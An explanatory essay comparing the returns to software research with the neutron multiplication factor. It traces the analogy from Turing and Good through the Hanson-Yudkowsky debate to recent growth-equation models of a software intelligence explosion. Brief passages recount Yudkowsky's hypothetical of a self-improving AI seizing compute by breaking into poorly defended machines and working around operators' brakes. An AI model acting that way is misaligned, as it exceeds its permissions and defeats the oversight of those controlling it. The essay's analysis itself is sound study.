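# Returns to software research compared with the neutron multiplication factor

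## Chain reactions and AI that improves AI

In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction grows if k is above one, holds steady if k is one, and dies out if k is below one. Some models of AI systems doing the research that improves AI software have the same threshold. In these models, the outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort behind it. In the simplest of them, progress speeds up without any new chips or people if r is above one and slows if r is below one.

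The comparison between minds and uranium dates back to 1950, long before r was introduced. People have since used it to make different points.

### Neutrons and their generations

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks in two, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and, on average, about 2.4 new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The neutrons from one round of fissions make up a generation, and the neutrons from the fissions they cause make up the next.

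Most neutrons in a reactor never cause a fission. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, traces 1,000 neutrons through one generation in a steady reactor. A few cause extra fissions while they are still moving fast, which brings the number up to 1,040. Then 140 escape from the core. As the other 900 slow down, uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, captures 180 of them. Another 100 escape after slowing, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the last 495, and the fissions that follow release 1,000 new neutrons. The new generation is the same size as the old one, so k is one. A change at any step would change k. For instance, a larger core raises it because a smaller fraction of the neutrons escapes, and a rod of neutron-absorbing metal lowers it by capturing some of them.

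DOE defines k as the number of neutrons produced by fission in one generation, divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the previous generation. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a chapter of an open textbook, defines it as the size of one generation divided by the size of the previous one. The two definitions agree because every neutron is eventually absorbed or leaks out of the core.

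If k stays the same from one generation to the next, each generation multiplies the population by k. After n generations, a starting population N₀ has become

N = N₀ × kⁿ

The effect on 1,000 neutrons can be illustrated with multiplication factors of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, which are the examples in training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency.

| Generations | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
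|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 590 | 1,000 | 1,611 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 13.8 million |

A reactor is subcritical when k is below one, critical when k equals one, and supercritical when k is above one. The first and last columns differ by a factor of about seven after ten generations and by a factor of several hundred million after a hundred. Much smaller departures from one also add up. In a worked example from DOE, k is 1.002, and 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after 50 generations. The time this takes depends on the length of a generation, which k does not measure.

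A subcritical reactor, one with k below 1, still amplifies the neutrons supplied to it, which matters for the comparison with AI. At k = 0.9, a single neutron has on average 0.9 successors in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. The total, counting the first neutron, is 1/(1 − k), which is 10. At k = 0.99 it is 100. Since a few uranium atoms split without any neutron striking them, new chains keep starting, and a subcritical pile of uranium settles at a steady level of activity that is higher the closer k is to 1. At k = 1 the sum is no longer finite, and above 1 the reaction no longer needs neutrons from outside.

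### The software loop

An AI system's software is everything about it that is not hardware: its algorithms, training methods and code. Research improves the software. For example, if someone finds a training method that reaches the same ability with half the computation, a company with a fixed stock of chips can get twice as much out of them.

While people do the research, better software may make them more productive, since their experiments need less compute, but it does not add researchers. Once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster or more capable ones. If those AI researchers find another improvement, the chips can do still more research.

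That feedback loop can still slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements early. If the next improvement takes three times as much work and the last one only doubled the amount of work the chips can do, progress slows, even though every improvement helped. If the next one takes only one and a half times as much work, it arrives sooner than the last. A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with the number of chips and of human researchers held fixed.

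*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops: one in which AI improves only software, one in which it also designs better chips, and one in which it also expands the industry that makes them. The software loop, which r describes, is the simplest to compare with a reactor because it needs no new factories.

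### Turing and Good

In a 1950 essay on whether machines can think, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, compared minds and machines to atomic piles. He was answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century writing on Charles Babbage's planned computer, that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. Turing allowed that a machine might be like a pile of less than critical size. A neutron entering such a pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, and an idea given to the machine would do the same. In a big enough pile, the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical.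 He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply, but nothing makes the mind better at having them, so the comparison is about originality rather than self-improvement. Turing told his readers that he did not mean the passage as a convincing argument.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added the missing feedback in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

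Good didn't specify how much each machine would improve on the last, and his argument seems to depend on it. Suppose that each machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the last: 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The machines keep getting better forever, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the premise that would rule this out. His "proportionality thesis" is that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from Good's passage and treated Chalmers's premise as an open quantitative question. He had put the same question in terms of uranium five years earlier.

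### The pile in the 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog for several weeks about how fast an AI system could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" was their word for a very fast rise. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a single system could go from modest abilities to overwhelming ones before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought this unlikely.

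Yudkowsky introduced the example of the first nuclear reactor in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008). The physicist Enrico Fermi tested the reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, at the University of Chicago in December 1942. His team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of it in stages. After each pull but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that the count would not level off this time, and it kept climbing until he shut the pile down.

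Yudkowsky concluded from this that a perfectly regular process can produce an abrupt change. Each generation of neutrons does the same thing as the one before, and each added layer of bricks is much like the last, yet the reaction dies out at k = 0.9994 and grows at k = 1.0006. This is why the pile behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56. So if self-improvements in an AI system trigger further self-improvements regularly enough, one can ask what the system's average multiplication factor is.

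He called the analogy inexact for two good reasons. Each step of self-improvement has to be a new invention, because a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, whereas a uranium nucleus splits in the same way every time. Discoveries also have no common unit. One could speak of a k for AI only as a broad average over many improvements.

A post from the following day gives what is probably the clearest small example in the debate, an optimizing compiler run on itself. Such a compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent more productive. The extra speed lets it get through more of its search for optimizations, and the second pass brings the total gain to 24 percent. The third brings it to 24.8 percent, and the total never exceeds 25. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book classifies this as a case of k below one.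 The arithmetic is the same as for the subcritical reactor. With k = 0.2, the sum 1/(1 − k) is 1.25.

EURISKO, a more ambitious case, was a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s that could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion at a war game without having played a human before. Then its progress stalled, even though Lenat helped it prune its rules. Its output fed back into its own workings more completely than in any earlier program Yudkowsky knew of, but its improvements still did not lead to enough new ones, which shows that this kind of feedback does not guarantee a k above one.

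Yudkowsky also described how an AI that was improving itself slowly might cross the critical threshold. It might get thousands of times more computing power by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended machines. Each later improvement to its code would run on all of that hardware and would be more likely to lead to others, much as each neutron in a larger pile has more uranium to pass through. This would not be a software intelligence explosion, which assumes that the hardware stays fixed. Yudkowsky made only qualitative forecasts because he expected real self-improvement to have too many jumps and bottlenecks for mathematics to predict its course.

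### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that tools can improve tools, and had opened the debate with that idea twelve days before the pile came up. He wrote that a set of tools may improve especially quickly when the cycles are short and each tool helps the next one a lot. But these bursts of improvement usually run out, he argued, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

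Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who led a team to do this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience in San Francisco. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently.

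Yudkowsky answered that k was below one in Engelbart's case. He said a computer might make its user 10 percent better at some problems, but much of the work was still done without its help, and the mouse did not design better mice. Hanson thought 10 percent was far too low and asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the part of the gain that goes back into making better tools, which neither of them had measured.

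A commenter under Yudkowsky's post raised a different kind of objection, to the comparison with the pile itself. Fermi had a powerful model that let him predict the threshold, the commenter noted, and Yudkowsky had no such model for AI. The commenter suggested that Hanson, if anyone in the debate, resembled Fermi, because he was forecasting from an established body of theory. Hanson was more modest, writing that economists' models of growth are nowhere near as precise as the model of nuclear fission, but that they seemed to him at least as well thought out and as well checked against reality as Yudkowsky's theories. Yudkowsky had written in the post that economists do not ask where discoveries come from. He withdrew the remark after Hanson and others pointed him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that studies this question. The equation behind r comes from the same line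 of economics.

In a later post, Hanson argued more generally that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that people should test them on nearby cases, which they know well, before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked which abstractions anyone could have tested before human intelligence arrived and then used to predict it. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well.

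Hanson seems to have had the stronger argument on method. The story of the pile makes it easy to believe that a process can have a threshold, but it isn't evidence that AI research has one, or of which side AI research is on. Engelbart's case is weaker evidence for Hanson than it may look, though, because people did nearly all of the thinking in Engelbart's loop. We can learn little from the fact that it died out about a loop in which the tools do the research themselves.

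### What the pile stands for

*Why AI may not foom* (2013), an essay on the blog LessWrong, lists a "supercritical nuclear chain reaction model" among the models of AI takeoff that the two men had discussed. Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile again that year, but wrote in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intended no argument by analogy. He meant the pile as a simple process to start from before moving to a complicated one. He described the neutron multiplication factor, k, as something like the return on investment for neutrons, and proposed to study the corresponding return for AI, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment.

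Yudkowsky then used k to sort the positions people held. If k is less than one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In his example, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets a return of only log(w), and reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later ones are hardly different. If k is slightly more than one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which suggests a metaphorical k a little above one, and on this view AI would gradually raise the growth rate without breaking the pattern. He attributed roughly this position to Hanson, but added that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is far above one and the gains come back quickly, the result is an "intelligence explosion", the position Yudkowsky defended. He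 argued that an AI could reinvest the gains from its discoveries in a bigger or faster brain, which humans have never been able to do.

He also pointed out a difference that would remain however k was refined. An AI with its own goals might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, while a heap of uranium does nothing to remove an absorbing rod that an operator has pushed in.

Two years later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that the sudden jump in explosive power brought by nuclear weapons has nothing to do with the analogy between AI research and a nuclear pile. The analogy concerns how a single pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as someone adds material. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as potent as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. That jump came from the move from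 chemical to nuclear energy, two sources of very different size with nothing in between, and not from chain reactions, which older explosives also used. Grace considered whether the need for a critical mass could explain the jump by ruling out small, weak nuclear weapons, and found that it could explain very little. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation, so even a gradual rise over that period would have packed about a thousand years of progress, at the historical rate, into each year. A critical threshold in AI research would therefore be no reason to expect a leap like the one from TNT to the atomic bomb.

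In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Its website retells the Chicago story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, this time emphasizing Fermi's knowledge of the threshold more than the threshold itself. The pile stood under the stands of a university sports ground in a large city, with no concrete containment, and high school dropouts had stacked the bricks. It did no harm because Fermi had worked out the rules beforehand and knew how far to go. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile.

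The account includes an invented dialogue about a pile built without someone like Fermi. One speaker is willing to keep adding bricks because every such process eventually reaches a limit and scientists disagree about where the danger begins. The other replies that the limit could be high and that disagreement about the threshold is a reason to worry more. Both replies seem right, but they assume that there is a threshold within reach, which is established for uranium but still in question for AI research. Hanson's 2008 demand for a model that has already worked on similar cases still applies here.

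Estimates of r, the returns to software research, are an attempt to replace the chain-reaction metaphor with the economists' equation for research. They are based on how much software has improved relative to the effort put into it. Fermi could calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor, before his team laid the last layer of bricks in the reactor, and he could predict what would happen if k was above or below one. Does r play the same role for software?

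## How the returns to software research are defined, and why one is the threshold

The number r comes from an equation that economists use to explain why growth has stayed roughly steady while research effort has risen. Many growth models of the early 1990s predicted that more researchers would mean faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this. He changed one of the models to fit that record by letting progress get harder as it goes on.

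### The research equation

The equation describes how fast a technology improves. For AI software, A is the software level, meaning how much useful research work a fixed stock of chips yields with current algorithms.

Doubling the number of researchers working at the same time rarely doubles the pace at which A rises, because some of them try the same things and others get in each other's way. The duplication parameter, λ, measures this loss. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

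The difficulty parameter, β, measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as A rises. If β is 0, they never get harder, and if β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same group of researchers can achieve.

With E for research effort, the equation is

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses this form. The growth rate is the percentage by which A grows per year, not the absolute amount it gains. If E stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. Steady growth therefore needs ever more research effort, which in Jones's account comes in the long run from a growing population.

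### How much harder ideas get

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising and each researcher was achieving less. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

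These figures give a rough estimate of β if we assume no duplication, so that λ is 1. Doubling every two years for forty years makes twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase in density. The growth rate stayed level, so the 18-fold rise in effort must have just offset the rise in difficulty, which in the equation is a million to the power β. That makes β about 0.2, as Jones reports. He gives about 3 for the US economy as a whole, also with λ at 1, and around 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

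Ideas got harder to find in all these cases, but at very different rates. Chip designers needed about four doublings of research effort to achieve twenty doublings of density. In the economy as a whole, one doubling of productivity takes about three doublings of research effort.

### From the equation to r

That comparison of doublings is what r measures. Suppose research effort and software both grow at steady rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the push from rising effort, E^λ, has to cancel the drag from rising difficulty, A^β. This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as effort does, so

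r = λ/β

The value of r is about 5 for Moore's Law and about a third for the US economy. It is higher when researchers duplicate less work and lower when progress gets harder more quickly.

The definition of r uses total research effort to date, not the number of people currently working. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that doubling a field's workforce overnight does not immediately double its level of technology, because that level reflects all the work done so far. In a year, 200 people add twice as much to total effort as 100 people do. When current effort grows at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so either measure gives the same r.

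A doubling of software is harder to define. A method that halves the computation needed to run a system clearly counts as one. But research also produces systems that can do things no earlier system could do with any amount of computation. Davidson and colleagues count a new ability as one doubling if it helps further research as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

A better researcher might solve a problem that no number of ordinary ones could, so some improvements in ability may not be equivalent to any gain in efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that if A measures only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labor and not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

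### Closing the loop

In Jones's basic model, the supply of researchers comes from outside. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, it comes from the software itself. Research effort is then the number of chips, c, multiplied by the amount of research each chip can do, which is A:

E = c × A

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts this into the research equation. The step is older than the recent work on AI. Ord traces it to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999, who applied it to AI workers speeding up Moore's Law. The result is

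growth rate of A = constant × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The remaining improvements also become harder to find, which divides that rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

If r is below one, β is larger than λ, so the exponent λ − β is negative and the growth rate falls as software improves. Software still gets better without limit in this model, but each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, with λ at 1 and β at 2, A rises by the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

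If r is exactly one, the effects cancel. The growth rate stays where it started, and software grows exponentially.

If r is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The equation then produces *singular growth*, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. The time until that date is 1 divided by the product of (λ − β) and the starting growth rate. For example, if software starts out doubling about every eight months, which is a continuous growth rate of 100 percent a year, and λ is 1 and β is 0.5, A reaches infinity in two years.

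Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. He suggests reading the date as physicists often read a singularity in a model, as a sign that something the model leaves out must become dominant before then. The equation could still describe a long stretch of progress up to that point, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

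Only λ and β affect the threshold, not the number of chips or the general productivity of researchers, which is part of the constant. A company with ten times as many chips would make faster progress at every software level, but its growth rate would rise or fall with A in the same way, since c appears only as a multiplier.

Setting E equal to c × A assumes that research needs only thinking. Epoch AI warns that experiments also need computing power, and that if better software doesn't greatly reduce how much they need, the equation overstates the case for a software explosion.

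### A worked example

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated the same logic with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, a fixed stock of chips can at first run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Software improves only through papers, and all AI researchers are equally productive. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

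Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, three times as many as the last. Two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months.

Now suppose that the number of papers needed for a doubling rises by only half each time. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in 1.5 months, and the third takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers finish in 1.125 months. If the number of papers instead doubles each time, every doubling takes two months.

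| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers triple each time | Papers double each time | Papers rise by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.125 months |
| 4 | 8 | 54 papers, 6.75 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.75 papers, 0.84 months |

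Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They take almost 19 years if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, 20 months if it doubles and about seven and a half months if it rises by half. In the last case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so as the number of doublings grows, the total time approaches 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 months, when the model reaches infinity.

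To find r, one compares doublings of software with the growth in the total number of papers. When the papers needed triple each time, the running totals are 2, 8, 26 and 80, and each is roughly three times the one before. Software therefore doubles once for each tripling of total research. A doubling of research is only part of a tripling, so it yields less than one doubling of software:

r = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63

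When the papers rise by half each time, total research ends up growing by half for each doubling of software. It takes about 1.71 such increases to double the total, so

r = ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.71

The first few totals don't fit these ratios exactly, because the toy model starts with no earlier research. They would fit if it started with one earlier paper in the tripling case, or four in the case where papers rise by half.

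An r of exactly one would be a coincidence if nothing were holding it there. Forethought suggests that people might hold it there without planning to. They could put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. AI progress would then be a little like a working reactor, whose operators keep k at one by moving the control rods.

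Progress can also be fast when r is below one. Forethought gives an example in which software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress might seem very fast to someone living through the first year in either case.

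### Harder ideas and faster progress

An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas are getting harder to find. In the toy model, ideas get harder to find in every column of the table, including the one that reaches infinity. Each doubling can take more work than the last, as long as it takes less than twice as much, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

When the number of papers needed rises by half each round, a first-round paper improves software by an average of 50 percent of its level at the start of the round. The figure falls to 33 percent in the second round and 22 percent in the third, so research becomes less productive in percentage terms. But each percentage applies to a larger workforce, so each paper adds more research capacity than those in earlier rounds. A first-round paper lets the chips run half an additional researcher, a second-round paper two thirds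 of one, and a third-round paper almost nine tenths.

If each doubling of the number of researchers takes twice as many papers as the last, every paper adds half a researcher. If it takes three times as many, each paper adds half a researcher during the first doubling, a third during the second, and less than a quarter during the third. So when no research is duplicated, r is above one if each unit of research adds more research capacity than the last, and below one if it adds less.

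Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not rule out a software explosion. It shows that β is above zero in the fields they studied, but an explosion requires only that β be below λ. Moore's Law has an r of about 5, even though it takes 18 times the effort it once did. It did not lead to a runaway increase in chip density, because its researchers were people and denser chips did not produce more researchers.

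Human history may contain a loop with r above one. Davidson and colleagues point out that a larger population can farm more land and also invent better ways of farming, so doubling the population has on average more than doubled output. For most of history, more food meant more people. By their figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has slowed since then, apparently because richer families have had fewer children and not because of a lack of ideas, so higher output no longer produces more people.

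### Why the equation has this form

The research equation assumes that each doubling of total effort produces the same number of doublings of software, at any level of effort. Forethought offers a theoretical reason for this. If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, researchers who start with the easy ones will need exponentially more work to keep up a steady flow of ideas. If each idea improves software by some percentage, that steady flow makes software grow exponentially. Effort and software then both grow exponentially, though not necessarily at the same rate, and r is software's growth rate divided by effort's.

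The main evidence comes from other technologies. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. This pattern has held for transistors and solar panels over several decades. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns production more than research, and firms may cut costs through practice alone. Forethought concedes this and lists the form of the equation among the more plausible sources of an error that would overturn its analysis.

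A different equation could remove the finite date. Ord considers a case in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Successive doublings then take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, so software would accelerate without end but never reach infinity at any date. The toy model's infinity at eight months therefore depends on the exact form of the equation, while the acceleration is less sensitive to it.

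### Other ways of writing the threshold

The literature uses several versions of these quantities, and some of them share a letter. Economists often write the equation for A's absolute gain each year instead of its growth rate, which multiplies both sides by A and turns A^(−β) into A^(1−β). Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes the exponent on A as φ. If φ is positive, past discoveries help each researcher make new ones, an effect he calls standing on shoulders. If φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, as fishing depletes a pond. Since β equals 1 − φ, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) equals λ/β.

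Ord also works with the absolute gain, which is proportional to A^(1+λ−β) once AI does all the research. He calls the exponent r, which makes it easy to confuse with λ/β.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a "total elasticity", the percentage by which the yearly gain in A rises when A itself is 1 percent higher, counting every way better software affects further progress. The direct effect is that earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, which contributes 1 − β. Better software also improves the AI systems that do research. If these systems do all the research, and A measures the research output of a fixed stock of chips, a 1 percent rise in A adds 1 percent to research effort and about λ percent to the yearly gain. The total is 1 + λ − β, the same as Ord's exponent.

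All of these numbers cross one at the same point, where λ equals β. Elsewhere they can be far apart.

| λ | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 1.42 | 0.75 times |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.87 times |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.57 times |

The rows where λ/β is 1.71 have equally favorable returns, but progress accelerates more gently where λ is 0.5, because the growing AI workforce duplicates more of its own work. This difference appears in the exponent 1 + λ − β but not in λ/β.

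Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their condition to include λ/β, which they call the "return to R&D". They multiply it by two factors: how much AI capability rises with the efficiency of algorithms, and how much research effort rises with AI capability. They need these factors because their A measures how little computation it takes to train a system to a given ability, not how much research the system can do. If A measures research output directly and AI does all the research, both factors equal one and the condition is that r exceeds one.

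The advantage of λ/β is that people can estimate it before AI does any of the research. If software and research effort have both been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, so people can calculate it without knowing λ or β separately. Those two growth rates don't determine how sharply progress would speed up or slow down once the loop closed, because that also depends on λ.

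## What multiplies in each case: matching r to k term by term

Both k and r divide a gain by a loss. For k, the gain is neutron production and the loss is absorption and leakage. In the steady reactor that DOE traces through one generation, both equal 1,040 neutrons.

In software research, the gain is λ and the loss is β. If AI systems do all the research, a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up progress by λ percent through the extra research and slows it by β percent because the next discoveries are harder to make.

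The software level can't be the counterpart of the neutron population. Absorption removes neutrons, but harder research doesn't destroy software, and in the research equation the software level keeps rising however low r is. If r is exactly one, software grows exponentially, while a neutron population with k at one stays the same size. The counterpart must therefore be some other quantity that stays constant when r is one.

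### A small lead in software

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines what happens to a small head start in AI research capability. The head start shrinks as research gets harder, but the extra research that better AI makes possible renews it. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" compares the two effects.

Two imaginary companies show how this works. They have the same number of chips, AI does all their research, and neither learns anything from the other. One company's software is at level 100 and the other's is at 101, a lead of 1 percent. The leader has slightly more research capacity, but it has also used up slightly more of the easy improvements. Suppose that λ is 1, so that no research is duplicated. The research equation then gives the leader's position at the moment the follower reaches 400:

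| β | r | Leader's software level | Leader's percentage lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 401 | 0.25% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 402 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 404 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 408 | 2% |

The percentage lead shrinks when r is below one, stays the same when r is one, and grows when r is above one. A neutron population depends on k in the same way.

The lead has to be measured as a percentage for this to work. In the second row, the absolute lead grows from one unit to two even though r is only 0.67, so someone who tracked the absolute lead would put the threshold in the wrong place.

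### Why the threshold is at one

Burtsev measures AI capability by the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. For each task, he takes the logarithm of the factor by which its cost has fallen since some starting date, then averages these logarithms. Equal steps on this scale are equal percentage improvements, so a head start is a percentage lead. He calls the scale a local coordinate for research capability rather than a universal measure of intelligence.

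Two quantities then decide what happens to a lead. The *gain* is the percentage by which research speeds up when capability rises by 1 percent. The *hardening* is the percentage by which it slows down because the remaining improvements are more difficult. The gain takes effect after a delay, since an improvement has to find its way into a working AI system before it can help with research. Burtsev's equation for a small head start is

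rate of change of head start = v × (gain × head start one delay ago − hardening × head start now)

where v is the rate at which capability is currently rising. His reproduction number is the gain divided by the hardening.

Without a delay, the head start changes at a percentage rate of v × (gain − hardening), so it grows if the gain is larger than the hardening and shrinks if it is smaller.

Burtsev shows that a delay doesn't move the threshold, using a standard result about systems with delayed feedback. The idea is to look for a head start that changes at a constant percentage rate, s. With g for the gain, σ for the hardening and τ for the delay, such a head start must satisfy

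s + vσ = v × g × e^(−sτ)

If g is larger than σ, the right side exceeds the left when s is zero. As s increases, the left side rises without limit and the right side never rises, so the two are equal at some positive s. The head start can therefore grow at that rate.

If g is smaller than σ, the left side is larger when s is zero, and no positive s makes the two sides equal. A head start might also oscillate as it grows, which corresponds to a complex value of s. But for any s that describes a head start that doesn't fade, the left side has a magnitude of at least vσ, and the right side has a smaller magnitude of at most vg. So every head start fades. If g equals σ, an s of zero solves the equation, and a head start can persist unchanged. The length of the delay affects how quickly a head start grows or fades, but not whether it grows, fades or persists.

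### Counting successors

Burtsev's number can also be read more literally, as a count of successors. *Why AI may not foom* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of k as the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. A head start in software has successors in much the same way.

Suppose software is improving at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5. If the leader's extra software did not speed up its research, its lead would fade at 50 percent a year, because the follower would still have easier improvements to find. At that rate, a unit of lead lasts two years on average. While it lasts, it produces new lead at a rate of 100 percent of its own size per year. Each unit therefore produces two new units on average, so r is 2.

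If β is 2 instead, a lead fades four times as fast and lasts half a year on average. Each unit of lead produces half a unit of new lead before it fades, so r is 0.5.

r and k are probably most alike here, since both equal the rate of production multiplied by the average lifetime. A neutron exists for a while, may cause a fission that releases others, and disappears. In software research, difficulty destroys only the lead, and the software itself remains.

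### From Burtsev's number to r

Burtsev does not write his reproduction number as λ/β, but it reduces to that ratio under the assumptions behind r. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, c, the research equation is

growth rate of A = constant × c^λ × A^λ × A^(−β)

Let x be the natural logarithm of A. The growth rate of A is then the rate at which x rises, and the equation becomes

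rate of change of x = (constant × c^λ) × e^(λx) × e^(−βx)

This has the same three parts as Burtsev's model. The term in brackets is the baseline productivity of research, e^(λx) is the feedback from better AI, and e^(−βx) is the growing difficulty. If x rises by 0.01, which is about 1 percent, the feedback term rises by about λ percent and the difficulty term falls by about β percent. The gain is therefore λ and the hardening is β, and

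reproduction number = gain / hardening = λ/β = r

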